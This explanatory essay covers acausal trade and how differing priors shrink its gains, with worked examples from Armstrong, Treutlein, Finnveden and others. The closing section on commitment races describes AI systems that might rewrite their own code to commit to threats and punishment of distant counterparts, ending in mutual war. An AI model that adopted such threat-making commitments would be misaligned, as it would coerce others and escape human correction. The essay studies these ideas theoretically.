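# Acausal trade when partners disagree about which agents exist and what they do

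## What acausal traders must assume about each other

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot interact. Each does something for the other because it predicts that the other does the same. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and borrows from bargaining theory, the part of economics that studies how parties divide the gains from an agreement.

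An agent's partner in an acausal trade may be certain to exist or merely possible. The agent cannot observe its partner, so it has to predict the partner from its own prior, the probabilities it assigns to worlds and the agents in them before any observation. Two agents with different priors may therefore disagree about whether a partner exists, how it acts and what it wants in return.

### From twins to strangers

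The usual starting point is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one program. Each copy cooperates or defects without seeing what the other does. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each copy therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. Under causal decision theory, which rates an act by its effects, each should defect, so both end up with 1.

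But the copies run the same code on the same input, so they cannot choose differently. They get either 2 each or 1 each, and a copy that takes this into account cooperates. Evidential decision theory, which rates an act by the outcomes to expect given that one performs it, supports this reasoning. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) states that functional decision theory and some variants of causal decision theory support it too. Douglas Hofstadter described this reasoning in the 1980s and called it superrationality.

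The argument works just as well if the copies never meet. Stuart Armstrong still thinks it matters whether they do. *“Fully” acausal trade* (2019) distinguishes a copy in the next room, with whom an agent will interact after both have decided, from a copy in another universe, with whom it never will.

The entry on acausal trade at LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this literature appeared, describes two agents, one that values time above all and another that values space. Either may find itself in an environment rich in the wrong resource. Suppose an agent in the right environment can produce 10 units of value for itself, while an agent in the wrong one can produce either 1 for itself or 10 for the other. If each environment is equally likely for each agent, an agent that serves only itself expects 5.5 units. If each agent serves the other whenever it lands in the wrong environment,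 each expects 10 units, 5 from its own efforts and 5 from the other's.

The obvious objection is that an agent could take the favour and return nothing. The answer given on LessWrong is that a good enough predictor would foresee this, even if the agent changed its mind at the last minute, and would withhold its half of the trade. This answer depends on how accurate the prediction is. A twin can predict its twin by looking at itself, but the time-valuing agent can't predict the space-valuing one this way and has to get its forecast from somewhere else.

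### Four things the prior has to supply

Call the two agents A and B. Before A can trade, its prior has to tell it:

1. how probable it is that B exists, given that A does;
2. what B values, since otherwise A cannot know what would count as a favour;
3. how B's conduct depends on B's prediction of A, including the terms on which B will deal;
4. what B believes about A, because B is working through this same list from the other side.

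The condition "given that A does" matters because A's existence can be evidence about B's. In *Acausal trade* (2017), Armstrong gives each of two agents its own probability of existing, and one agent's existence need not be independent of the other's. Suppose each probability is one half. If a separate coin flip decides whether each agent exists, A should give B a probability of one half. If a single flip decides which of them exists, A can conclude from its own existence that B does not exist.

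A little arithmetic shows how the beliefs combine. Let c be what the favour costs A, and v what B's favour would be worth to A. Let e be the probability that B exists. Let r₁ be the probability that an existing B does its favour if A does, and r₀ the same probability if A does not. Then A gains in expectation by taking part if

e × (r₁ − r₀) × v > c.

With c = 2, v = 10, e = 0.5, r₁ = 0.9 and r₀ = 0.1, the left side is 4, so A should take part. If B helps everybody, A has no reason to take part, because r₁ and r₀ are equal and the left side is zero.

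Suppose B faces the same costs and benefits but gives A only a 0.2 probability of existing. B's left side is then 1.6, which is less than the cost, so B declines. If A knows this, it has to set r₁ to zero and decline too, even though its own estimate of B's existence hasn't changed. A therefore needs to know B's prior as well as its own, which is why the list includes the fourth item.

In this example, A and B have different priors over which agents exist. They could instead agree completely on which agents exist but disagree about what those agents do, including how they respond to predictions about others. A may think that agents of both kinds repay a predicted favour, while B thinks that agents of A's kind take favours and return none. Or both may expect repayment but disagree about the going rate, with A thinking it is one unit for one and B thinking it is two for one.

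The distinction between disagreeing about which agents exist and disagreeing about what they do depends partly on how the agents are defined. If "B who repays" and "B who does not" are treated as two possible agents, a disagreement about what B does becomes a disagreement about which of them exists. Treutlein takes a similar approach and finds that doubt about whether a counterpart cooperates can be included in the weight given to its type. In the inequality above, too, halving e has the same effect as halving r₁ − r₀. This approach works less well for disagreement about terms. If e is low, A should give less, or nothing. If A believes that B insists on two for one, A should instead make a different offer, and that offer may be wrong.

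It is also harder in principle to determine what agents do than which agents exist. A complete census of the universe would settle which exist, but what B does depends on what B predicts A will do, and what A does depends on what A predicts B will do. Treutlein points out that an agent in this position cannot first form its beliefs about the other and then choose, because forming those beliefs already involves some of the choosing.

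Writers differ over what links the two agents' choices. Evidential cooperation in large worlds, the version Treutlein studies, relies on correlated decisions. People on Earth cooperate with similar agents elsewhere in a very large universe, and take their own cooperation as evidence that those agents cooperate too. In other accounts, the agents simulate each other or prove theorems about each other's source code. Treutlein sees no principled distinction between evidential cooperation and trade by simulation, though he thinks only superhuman AI systems could trade by simulation. All of these mechanisms require an agent to have beliefs about which other agents exist. An agent that uses simulation has to decide whom to simulate, and one that uses proofs has to know whose code to prove things about. An agent that relies on correlation needs a view of how many similar agents there are and what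 they want.

### Updateless choice

Much of the discussion concerns an unusual kind of agent, usually introduced with Vladimir Nesov's thought experiment *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. It lands tails, and Omega asks you for $100. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. You will never meet Omega again.

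Paying now costs $100 and brings nothing. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying had an expected value of

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing had an expected value of zero. Both causal and evidential decision theory refuse once the coin has come up tails, although they would have favoured a binding promise beforehand, as LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes. An updateless agent pays. It follows the policy that its prior rates best, even after learning which world it is in.

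Wei Dai gave the idea its first systematic form in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai's agent has a fixed list of programs, each representing a way the world might be, and a weight for how much each one counts. When the agent observes something, it chooses the response with the best weighted outcome across the whole list, rather than setting the weights of the excluded worlds to zero and rescaling the rest. A world in which the agent never makes that observation can still affect the choice if something in it, such as Omega's prediction, depends on the agent's response.

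In a later version the agent chooses everything at once. As McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, sets it out, the agent considers every policy f, meaning every complete assignment of outputs to possible inputs, and computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E).

Here E is a joint history of all the worlds on the list, U(E) is how much the agent likes that history, and M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent follows f. The sum runs over all such histories. The agent chooses the policy with the highest sum before it receives any input, and afterwards it only looks up what that policy prescribes.

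The agent still responds to what it observes. In one of Dai's examples, balls are drawn without replacement from an urn of five red and five white, and the agent scores points for accurate probabilities. The best policy gives red a probability of one half at first, four ninths after one red ball, and so on, matching the share of red balls left, just as updating by Bayes' rule would. The two methods agree here because the agent's score in one draw order doesn't depend on what it would have said in another. They differ when what happens in one world depends on what the agent would do in another, which is the normal case in acausal trade.

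Commenters on Nesov's post pointed out that the right policy depends on which predictors one expects. One of them proposed No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused to pay Omega. Another imagined a box from which No-mega comes out with probability p and Omega comes out otherwise. On Nesov's figures, a policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. An updateless agent therefore pays if its prior puts p at 20% and refuses if its prior puts p at 50%. In the second case it refuses even after Omega comes out, because it still counts the worlds in which No-mega would have come out instead. One commenter thought this was obviously wrong, because the agent could use its posterior, the probabilities it holds after updating, which is better than an old prior. The updateless reply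 is that people who decide by their posterior refuse to pay Omega, and so lose the $4,950 that a policy of paying is worth on average when Omega is the predictor.

Armstrong gives a similar example, in which a single coin decides whether A or B exists. An agent that updates on its own existence knows that the other doesn't exist, so it has no reason to help. *Acausal trade* also considers agents that settle their terms before the universe begins and before any of them exists, and these agents can have a reason to help each other. An updateless agent may therefore have more trading partners than one that updates, and its prior has to describe all of them.

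### Why evidence does not settle it

People who disagree about an ordinary matter can go and look, but acausal traders cannot do this when they disagree about agents in regions that send them no signal. Suppose A gives odds of 4 to 1 that most agents in such regions repay predicted favours, and B gives odds of 1 to 4. By Bayes' rule, an observation multiplies each trader's odds by how much more likely that observation is if most of these agents repay favours than if most do not. Because the regions send no signal, every observation is equally likely on both hypotheses, so the multiplier is 1. After any number of observations, A is still at 4 to 1 and B at 1 to 4.

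Agents can have indirect evidence about each other. People know that other people are much like themselves without having met most of them. A suggestion on LessWrong is that a superintelligence might expect others to exist because intelligence is useful for almost any goal. Such arguments can narrow a disagreement, perhaps by a lot, but they all infer distant facts from local ones, and how much the local facts reveal depends on the prior. Two agents can therefore draw different conclusions about another universe from the same local facts, and neither will receive any evidence from that universe to correct it.

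A classical theorem of probability theory does not guarantee that agents in separate universes will come to agree about how other agents behave. Roughly, the theorem is that two people who watch the same endless stream of events will come to predict its future alike if their priors have common support, meaning that they give non-zero probability to the same possibilities. It covers predictions about the stream they share. Agents in separate universes share no stream, and neither ever observes the conduct they disagree about.

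Updateless agents pose a further obstacle, because even if evidence did arrive, it would not change their weights. Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), objects to any suggestion that such agents refuse to learn. He says they learn and then react to the news as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto accepts this but replies that the earlier self had to decide, based on its prior, which news to react to and how, and agents with different priors will decide differently. That seems right, and the box with No-mega in it is a small example, since both agents see Omega and understand the offer perfectly but still do opposite things.

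### Common priors and bargains

Game theorists often avoid the difficulty by assuming a common prior, from which all the agents' beliefs can be derived by updating on what each has observed. Agents with a common prior can still disagree sharply. Suppose there are two types of agent, and the common prior gives probability 0.4 to both agents being type 1, 0.4 to both being type 2, and 0.1 to each mixed case. An agent that finds it is type 1 concludes that the other is type 1 with probability 0.8, while an agent that finds it is type 2 gives that probability 0.2. Each could work out the other's belief from the common prior if it knew the other's type. Without a common prior, they would have no shared set of probabilities to work from. Treutlein assumes a common prior for evidential cooperation and is unsure how far the scheme breaks down without it.

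Even agents who agree on every fact have to settle how to split the gains from trade. Treutlein adapts a case from Armstrong in which Alice has 10 units of a resource, Bob has 5, and each can spend their units on either agent's goals. Alice's utility is the total spent on her goals. Bob's utility has diminishing returns that apply separately to each agent's spending, so x units spent on his goals by either agent yield √(2x). If each spends everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. This is the disagreement point, the outcome if they don't reach a bargain.

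They can do better if Alice spends 1 unit on Bob, while Bob spends 3 on himself and 2 on Alice. Alice then has a utility of 11 and Bob about 3.86. But if each of them spent 2 units on Bob, Alice would still have 11 and Bob would have 4. The first bargain is therefore not Pareto-optimal, since one party could be made better off without making the other worse off. This mistake is easy to make from a distance. Both parties were generous, but they weighed Alice's utility against Bob's at different rates.

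Many bargains pass the test, and they favour Alice or Bob to different degrees. The Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, picks the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the two utilities under the bargain and d₁ and d₂ are those at the disagreement point. For Alice and Bob it has each of them spend about 1.85 units on Bob and the rest on Alice. She ends up with about 11.3 and he with about 3.84.

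For agents who cannot talk, Treutlein favours this solution because it follows from a few plausible axioms, so others looking for a principled answer may well find the same one. Rival solutions have their own axioms, and an agent that expects its counterpart to use one of them will aim for a different split.

The calculation assumed that Alice and Bob both exist and know it. If Alice, in her own universe, is unsure whether Bob exists, she gives up 1.85 units for certain and receives 3.15 only if he does, so she expects to gain only if she puts the probability of his existence above about 59%. By the same reasoning, Bob must put the probability of hers above about 65%. If either probability is lower than that, the party who holds it expects to lose from this bargain, and the two need a different one based on expected gains. Each party's expected gain depends on that party's own probabilities,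 so Alice cannot write down the product to be maximised until she knows what Bob believes about her.

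## The view that disagreement shrinks the gains from trade

An agent that doubts whether its counterpart exists expects less from a trade and will offer less in return. On the simplest view of disagreement, doubt only reduces the gains from trade. If the doubt is strong enough, the parties stop trading and each pursues its own goals, but neither is worse off for having considered the trade. Armstrong's 2017 series *Acausal trade* and Treutlein's model of evidential cooperation, written in 2018 and revised in 2023, both quantify this reduction.

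### Armstrong's separate rooms

Armstrong starts with N rooms. The agent in room i exists with probability pᵢ and tries to maximise its own utility uᵢ. It can act only inside its room, where it can accept a lower uᵢ to raise the utility of agents in other rooms. For simplicity, Armstrong leaves out infinite universes and treats a deal as fair if both sides benefit equally.

In an example with two agents in separate rooms, helping the other agent gets harder the more an agent has already helped. An agent that has already raised the other's utility by x gives up its own utility at a rate of x per unit to raise it further, so it gives up x²/2 in total to raise the other's utility by x. If both agents certainly exist, each should keep helping until it would give up as much for the next unit as it gets in return, which happens at x = 1. Each then gives up 1/2 and receives 1, for a net gain of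 1/2.

Now suppose each gives the other only a probability q of existing. A unit of help is worth giving only while it costs less than q, so each agent stops at x = q and pays q²/2. With probability q there is someone in the other room, who gives q. The expected gain is

q × q − q²/2 = q²/2.

The gain is 0.5 at q = 1, 0.125 at q = 0.5, and 0.005 at q = 0.1. Halving the probability cuts the gain to a quarter.

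Armstrong calls this the "double decrease". The agent is less likely to receive a gift, and the gift is also smaller because the giver has the same doubts. Cutting back is still the right response, because if both agents kept giving a full unit at q = 0.5, each would give up 1/2 for an even chance of receiving 1, so its expected gain would be zero.

The calculation uses the same q for both agents, so they are equally uncertain, but it extends to agents who disagree. Suppose A assigns probability a to B's existence, and B assigns probability b to A's. If they know each other's probabilities and choose the Nash bargaining solution, A raises B's utility by the cube root of a²b, B raises A's by the cube root of ab², and each agent's expected gain is half the square of the utility it gives the other. When a and b are both 0.5, each gains 0.125, as before. If b falls to 0.2 while a stays at 0.5,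 A gives 0.37 and its gain falls by almost half, to 0.068, while B gives 0.27 and gains 0.037.

Part of that loss comes from B's extra doubt and part from the disagreement itself. If A and B each put the probability at 0.35, the average of 0.5 and 0.2, they would expect to gain about 0.123 between them, compared with about 0.105 when they disagree.

### The agent nobody expects

A gap like the one between 0.5 and 0.2 could easily arise for an unusual agent, because distant agents know nothing specific about it. *Acausal trade* describes them as having a statistical picture of how universes begin and how often life evolves, and perhaps the results of some simulations. If this picture makes an agent seem improbable, that agent cannot tell them that it exists and that they should trade with it more.

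An agent's own existence is evidence of how common its type is, but only for itself and others of that type. Suppose that agents of type X make up either one in a thousand of all agents or one in a million, and that everyone initially gives the higher figure a probability of 1%. An outsider then expects about 11 X agents per million. An X agent that treats itself as a random draw from all agents raises the 1% to about 91%, and expects about 910 per million. Both have reasoned correctly from the same prior, yet their estimates differ by a factor of more than 80. Armstrong concludes that such an agent will trade mostly with its own type, since no one else can make the same update.

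An unusual agent also has less reason to cooperate. Armstrong imagines that many humans share one utility function and that one of them becomes "utility-dictator" and decides for everyone. By coincidence, this person's decisions have no connection with anyone else's. Distant agents do not know this and treat humanity according to what they expect of a typical human, so the dictator can refuse to trade and lose nothing. The humans cannot arrange this on purpose, because a dictator chosen for this quality would no longer surprise the distant agents.

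Armstrong adds that there might be no acausal trade at all if every agent were unusual enough. An enormous number of possible partners could offset this, since an agent may gain a good deal in total even if it expects very little from each.

### Treutlein's types

Treutlein replaces the rooms with a Bayesian game, a standard tool for situations in which players do not know whom they are facing. Each of the n players is in its own universe and has a type, which specifies what it values and what it can do. A prior gives the probability of each combination of types. Each player learns its own type and updates on it, so a player of type t assigns probability p(t′|t) to any given other player having type t′.

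Two assumptions keep the model manageable. The first is that a player's utility is a sum of separate contributions from all the players. This fits someone who wants as much total well-being as possible, but it does not fit someone who cares about the average across all universes. The second is that only types matter, so two players of the same type hold the same beliefs and act alike. If u(t′→t) is the utility that a player of type t′ produces for type t, then a player of type t expects

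EU(t) = u(t→t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′|t) × u(t′→t),

where the sum runs over all types, including t itself. The first term is what the player does for itself, and the second is what it expects from everybody else.

With only three players and even chances, the first term matters a lot: a player expects two players of its own type, counting itself, and one of the other. With a very large number of players the first term hardly counts, and a proposed deal benefits type t if

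Σ p(t′|t) × (what t gains from a cooperating t′) > p(t|t) × (what t loses when its own type cooperates),

where the sum now covers only the other types.

The right-hand side is the total sacrifice made by all players of type t, since they all act alike, and not just the sacrifice that one player makes in its own universe. If type t thinks that 75% of players share its type and 25% belong to a single other type, it benefits from a deal only if the help from each player of the other type is worth more than three times what each player of its own type gives up. If it thinks that all players share its type, no deal can benefit it.

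Rarity alone does not prevent trade. Treutlein gives an example in which three quarters of all players are of one type and a quarter are of the other, and both types know this. With square-root returns to resources, the Nash bargaining solution raises the common type's utility by about 23% compared with no deal, and the rare type's by more than half. The rare type does well because both types agree on how common it is, and Armstrong's unusual agent cannot count on such agreement.

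### How fast the gains fall

Treutlein uses an example with two types to examine how differing beliefs affect the gains from trade. The types are equally common overall but correlated, so each type thinks other players probably share its own type. Each type assigns credence p to another player sharing its type and 1 − p to that player being of the other type. All players have the same resources and can spend them on either type's goals. They choose the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the sum of the two types' expected utilities because the situation is symmetrical.

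In the first case, spending a share s of one's resources on a goal yields √s. A player of type 1 should choose s to maximise

p × √s + (1 − p) × √(1 − s),

because what it produces for its own type has weight p and what it produces for the other type has weight 1 − p. The best choice is to give away a share of (1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²). Without a deal, each type would expect p. With the deal, it expects √(p² + (1 − p)²), so the proportional gain is

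√(p² + (1 − p)²) / p − 1.

In the second case, utility is the logarithm of the resources spent, and each player has r units. The best choice is now to give away a share of exactly 1 − p, and the proportional gain is

[p × log(pr) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)r)] / (p × log r) − 1.

The table gives the results for Treutlein's two formulas, with r set at 10⁹ in the logarithmic case.

| Credence p that others share one's type | Share given away, square root | Gain, square root | Share given away, logarithm | Gain, logarithm |
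|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 41% | 50% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 10% | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 9% |

The square-root column shows Armstrong's double decrease again. When 1 − p is small, the gain is close to (1 − p)²/2, which has the same form as his q²/2. In the logarithmic column, the gain falls roughly in proportion to 1 − p.

The case p = 0.9 shows why. With square-root returns, a player of the other type gives away 1.2% of its resources, which yields about 11% of the utility that giving everything would. The expected gain is small both because the counterpart is unlikely to be there and because it gives little if it is. With logarithmic returns, it gives away 10% of its resources, or 10⁸ units. Since log 10⁸ is eight ninths of log 10⁹, this yields 89% of the utility that giving everything would, so the expected gain falls mainly because the counterpart is less likely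 to be there. Treutlein connects the logarithmic case with Eric Drexler's "Paretotopia", a world with such plentiful resources that reaching an agreement at all matters far more to everyone than getting a larger share.

The size of the stock matters too. With 100 units instead of 10⁹, the logarithmic gains are about 70%, 17% and 3%.

Adding a constant to a utility function changes these percentages without changing what the agent prefers. A safer measure is the share of the gain at p = 0.5 that remains at higher values of p. With square-root returns, about 20% remains at p = 0.75 and under 3% at p = 0.9. With logarithmic returns and 10⁹ units, about 48% and 18% remain, so the contrast between the two kinds of returns also holds on this measure.

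Disagreement shrinks the gains from trade most when returns are constant. If each unit of resources always yields the same amount of utility, whichever goal it serves, a player in this model should spend everything on its own type as soon as p exceeds 0.5. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible is in roughly this position. It can still gain from trade, but only if producing what its counterpart wants takes fewer resources than producing what it wants itself.

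### How high the credence should be

If p is close to 1, the gains from trade are small even with logarithmic returns. At p = 0.99, the gain is about 0.7% with logarithmic returns and 10⁹ units, and about 0.005% with square-root returns. Two writers think p should be very high, at least where trade depends on correlated decisions.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents' decisions are plausibly much more correlated with the decisions of agents who share their values than with those of other agents. Treutlein gives a type less weight when its correlation is in doubt, so this would raise the effective p.

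Buhler (2023), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, argues for a similar conclusion. ("ECL" is evidential cooperation in large worlds, and "cause prio" is the choice of which charitable causes to put first.) Buhler argues that for two agents' decisions to be correlated, the agents must accept the same decision theory, process evidence in similar ways, and have met with compatible evidence. Two agents are far more likely to have all this in common through a shared origin than by coincidence, just as two animals that look and behave alike are usually related. But a shared origin also tends to produce shared values. In Buhler's example, anyone who thinks that a woman named Alice after lunch is more likely to be correlated with Alice before lunch than with a random cooperator from elsewhere in the universe has accepted the main premise.

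On this argument, the agents correlated with Alice either share her values, in which case there is nothing to trade, or have values she cannot predict, in which case she does not know what to give them. Buhler admits that parts of the case rest on intuition, and later published the piece with a warning that it might no longer reflect its author's views. The lunch comparison shows only that one particular relative of Alice is a better bet than one particular stranger. There may be vastly more strangers than relatives, and p depends on the totals. The argument is also weaker against trade by simulation, because an agent that can work out what a stranger will do does not need to resemble the stranger.

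### Common priors and updateless traders

The common prior that Treutlein assumes restricts how far the types can differ. The probability that a pair of players is mixed must come out the same whichever type one starts from, so

p(1) × p(2|1) = p(2) × p(1|2).

If agents share a prior, two equally common types must assign each other equal credence. If type 1 assigns type 2 a credence of 0.5 and type 2 assigns type 1 only 0.2, then type 2 must be two and a half times as common as type 1. Agents with different priors can hold these credences even if the two types are equally common.

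Treutlein also uses the common prior to set the weights in the Nash bargaining solution. When there are several types, he weights each type's gain by its prior probability, a rule he takes from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. One advantage of this rule is that splitting one type into two identical ones leaves the outcome unchanged. Agents with different priors would compute different weights, and so different bargains. Treutlein says that dropping the common prior might reduce the gains further or might "completely break the analysis".

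Whether the beliefs come from one prior or two matters a lot for updateless agents. In the toy cases, the whole reduction in gains comes from updating. Every player gives each type a probability of one half before learning its own type, and concludes that others are probably like itself only afterwards. An updateless agent doesn't make this update. If it also cares about how its values fare in every possible world, including worlds without anybody of its type, it gives both types a weight of one half whatever p is. With square-root returns, its gain is then 41% even at p = 0.9.

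Armstrong excludes this kind of bargain from his model and argues against it in *Acausal trade*. He says that an agent that already exists has nothing to gain by honouring a deal with agents that do not exist. He compares such a deal to insurance against never having existed, which an agent could buy only once it existed and knew it did not need the cover. He allows that the deal could benefit the agent if a large network of agents enforced it, or if worlds in which the agent never existed were real and the agent cared about what happened there.

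Armstrong's argument gives an ordinary agent a reason not to adopt the policy, but it will not persuade an agent that is already updateless. In *Acausal trade*, he notes that allowing the deals he sets aside might turn acausal trade into something quite different, in which all agents maximise a single utility function drawn from a universal prior.

Refusing to update does not help if the priors themselves differ. Suppose A's prior is that 90% of all agents are of A's type, and B's prior is that 90% are of B's type. The weights are then the same as in the toy case with p = 0.9, and the gain with square-root returns is again 0.6%. These weights come from the priors, so refusing to update leaves them unchanged.

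### Finding a rate of exchange

The toy cases are symmetrical, so an even exchange is the obvious choice for both types. It is no longer obvious when one side has more doubt than the other. A constructed example with constant returns shows the difficulty.

A can pay any amount x to give B 3x, and B can pay any amount y to give A 3y. Let a be A's credence that B is a reciprocating partner, meaning one that exists and pays its share if and only if A does. Let b be B's credence that A is such a partner. A gains in expectation if 3ay > x, and B gains if 3bx > y. Any rate of exchange y/x that suits both must therefore satisfy

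1/(3a) < y/x < 3b.

Such a rate exists only if 9ab > 1.

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, 9ab is 1.35. A wants at least 67 cents from B for every dollar it pays, and B will pay up to 90 cents, so they could settle on 80 cents. If A pays $10 and B pays $8, A expects 0.5 × $24 = $12 and B expects 0.3 × $30 = $9, so both expect to gain. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, 9ab is only 0.9. A still wants at least 67 cents, but B will pay no more than 60, so they do not trade. If both do exist and would have reciprocated, they miss a trade in which $10 from each would have brought each of them $30.

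Disagreement, and not just the amount of doubt, prevents the trade here. If both credences were 0.35, the average of 0.5 and 0.2, then 9ab would be about 1.1 and both sides would gain from an even exchange.

In Armstrong's two rooms, some trade survives any amount of doubt, because the first bit of help requires almost no sacrifice. Here every unit of help requires the same sacrifice, so trade stops abruptly when the product of the credences falls too low. *Asymmetric ECL* (Finnveden, 2023) gives the general rule for two parties when at least one can scale its contribution up or down. Each party has a perceived influence, the amount by which it thinks its own cooperation raises the probability of the other's, and a leverage, the benefit it can deliver per unit of its own sacrifice. A deal that suits both exists if the product of the two influences and the two leverages exceeds 1. In the constructed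 example both leverages are 3, which gives the 9. If both were 10, credences just above 0.1 on each side would be enough.

The rule allows more deals when there are many agents of each kind. In Finnveden's example, Alice wants paperclips and can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1. Bob wants staples and can make either for $6. Alice can therefore make six staples for each paperclip she gives up, and Bob can make one paperclip for each staple he gives up. If each has a perceived influence of 0.1 on the other, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, and there is no deal.

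Now fill the universe with agents like Alice and agents like Bob, and suppose each has a perceived influence of 0.2 on others of its own kind. Most of the cost to Alice now lies in the paperclips that other agents like her stop making, and she has only a limited influence on those too. What counts is her influence on Bob's kind relative to her influence on her own, and the same goes for Bob. The product becomes

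(0.1/0.2) × (0.1/0.2) × 6 × 1 = 1.5,

so a deal is possible. This agrees with the condition in Treutlein's model, where the credence in one's own type weights the cost. A low credence in one's counterparts does less damage if one has little influence on one's own kind as well.

The number of agents on each side drops out of this calculation only if both sides agree on it. Finnveden notes that disagreement about numbers could prevent a deal, or more rarely make one possible, and that it could arise naturally as each agent updates on its own existence. If Alice thinks that her kind is twice as common as Bob's, and Bob thinks the reverse, each of them halves the benefit relative to the cost. The product falls from 1.5 to 0.375, and the deal fails. In this example, the deal would fail even if each side thought its own kind only about 23% more common than the other.

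Finnveden says everyone would need common knowledge of the quantities in these calculations. Finnveden is optimistic that cooperation could survive a fair amount of variation and uncertainty, but expects fair deals would be harder to find. Finnveden also asks whether the procedure still works when everyone is guessing wildly about everyone else's beliefs.

The constructed example suggests that it may not. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, A can work out from its own credence that it needs at least 67 cents from B for each dollar it pays, but it would have to know b to find the most B would pay. B knows that it can pay up to 90 cents, but it would have to know a to find the least A would accept. Suppose each assumes that the other's credence is the same as its own. A then takes both credences to be 0.5 and settles on an even exchange as the obvious rate. B takes both to be 0.3, finds that 9 × 0.3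 × 0.3 is 0.81, which is less than 1, and concludes that no rate would suit them both. A pays its $10 and B pays nothing, although both would have expected to gain at 80 cents on the dollar.

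## The view that disagreement makes commitments clash

A loses only the $10 it gave and didn't get back. Losses in the models so far can't get much worse than this, because agents can only give help or withhold it. But an agent that can make things a distant counterpart values can usually also make things the counterpart hates, so it can make threats as well as offers, and can punish the counterpart instead of just declining to help. If two agents have each committed to punishing the other, bargaining can leave both worse off than if neither had thought about the other.

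On this view, differing priors do more than shrink the gains. They lead agents to bind themselves to policies that do not fit together.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their present options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to credible threats, unless doing so would hurt its reputation too much. Among these agents, which Kokotajlo calls bullies and cowards, whoever commits first has a large advantage. The result is a commitment race, in which each agent gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to.

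The standard illustration is the game of Chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other can now only swerve or crash. If both do it at the same moment, they crash.

Agents in separate universes have no common clock, so Kokotajlo uses "first" to refer to the order in which an agent learns things. If B works out what A has committed to before settling its own policy, A has moved first, even if A lives a billion years later. An acausal trader has to predict its counterpart, and the better it predicts, the more likely it is to move second.

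Kokotajlo says that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so an agent that expects to bargain has a reason to become updateless early. But real agents haven't worked out everything that follows from what they know, and they have to decide how long to think about game theory and other agents before they commit. Bluffing doesn't help an agent if others can predict its reasoning.

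One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee the clash and commit to something better. Kokotajlo replies that all of them would gain from learning more before committing, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger part of a growing pot or leave it for the other. Both do well if they leave it for a long time, but in the textbook solution the first player takes it at once.

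Another objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among humans. Kokotajlo answers that humans cannot bind themselves at will, whereas an AI system might be able to do so just by altering its code. Such a system might also be harder to retaliate against and care less about its reputation. He does not say that disaster is the default outcome, and he is not certain that the problem is a big one.

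The race depends on some agents yielding. Nobody gains by threatening an agent known never to give in, so an agent might resolve to resist all bullying. In Kokotajlo's main example, two agents do this.

### Two definitions of bullying

The agents think about commitment races for a while, and each modifies itself to punish heavily anyone who bullies it. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution allows. The other sets the limit by the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Years later they meet, disagree about what counts as bullying, and go to war.

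A small constructed example shows how much the two standards can differ. A and B have 100 units of a resource to divide. A can use any amount, but B can use at most 60. Each one's utility is the number of units it uses, and both get zero if they never bargain.

The Nash solution gives each 50, which maximizes the product of their gains. B's limit of 60 makes no difference, since B does not reach it.

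For the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution the limit does matter. A could have hoped for 100 at best and B for 60, so each gets the same fraction f of those amounts:

100f + 60f = 100, so f = 0.625.

A gets 62.5 and B gets 37.5.

Suppose A follows the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B follows the Nash solution. A demands 62.5 units and B demands 50, for a total of 112.5 when only 100 are available. Each sees the other as a bully and punishes it. If they swapped standards, A would demand 50 and B would demand 37.5, so their demands would not conflict and 12.5 units would go unclaimed.

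Each agent could avoid the war by accepting the other's standard, so whether it insists on its own should depend on what it expects. Suppose that a war leaves each of them at −50. A is 95% confident that agents like B use the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and B is 95% confident that agents like A use the Nash solution. By insisting, A expects

0.95 × 62.5 − 0.05 × 50 ≈ 56.9,

which is better than the 50 it could have safely. B expects 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 50 = 45, better than a safe 37.5. Both insist, and both end up at −50.

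The commitments clash only if both agents are wrongly confident that the other will go along. A insists only if it puts the chance that B will go along above about 89%, and B's threshold for A is 87.5%. These thresholds are higher when war would be worse. Agents with moderate doubts would settle for less and avoid war, though they might leave some of the resource unclaimed.

### Looking first or committing first

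Soto thinks the problem is more fundamental than a disagreement over two definitions of fairness. The argument begins with the fact that an agent that lets its action depend on some piece of information can choose the best response to whatever it learns. For example, a driver who watches the other car can always avoid a crash. But this also gives the other driver power over the watching driver. If the other driver foresees this policy, they will go straight, knowing that the watching driver will swerve.

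Whether the protection is worth the exploitation depends on which counterparts the agent is likely to meet. Soto sees no rule that could settle this for every agent regardless of its beliefs. The agent cannot study its counterparts more closely first, because whether to do so is part of the decision. It has to rely on its prior, and policies chosen from different priors may be incompatible.

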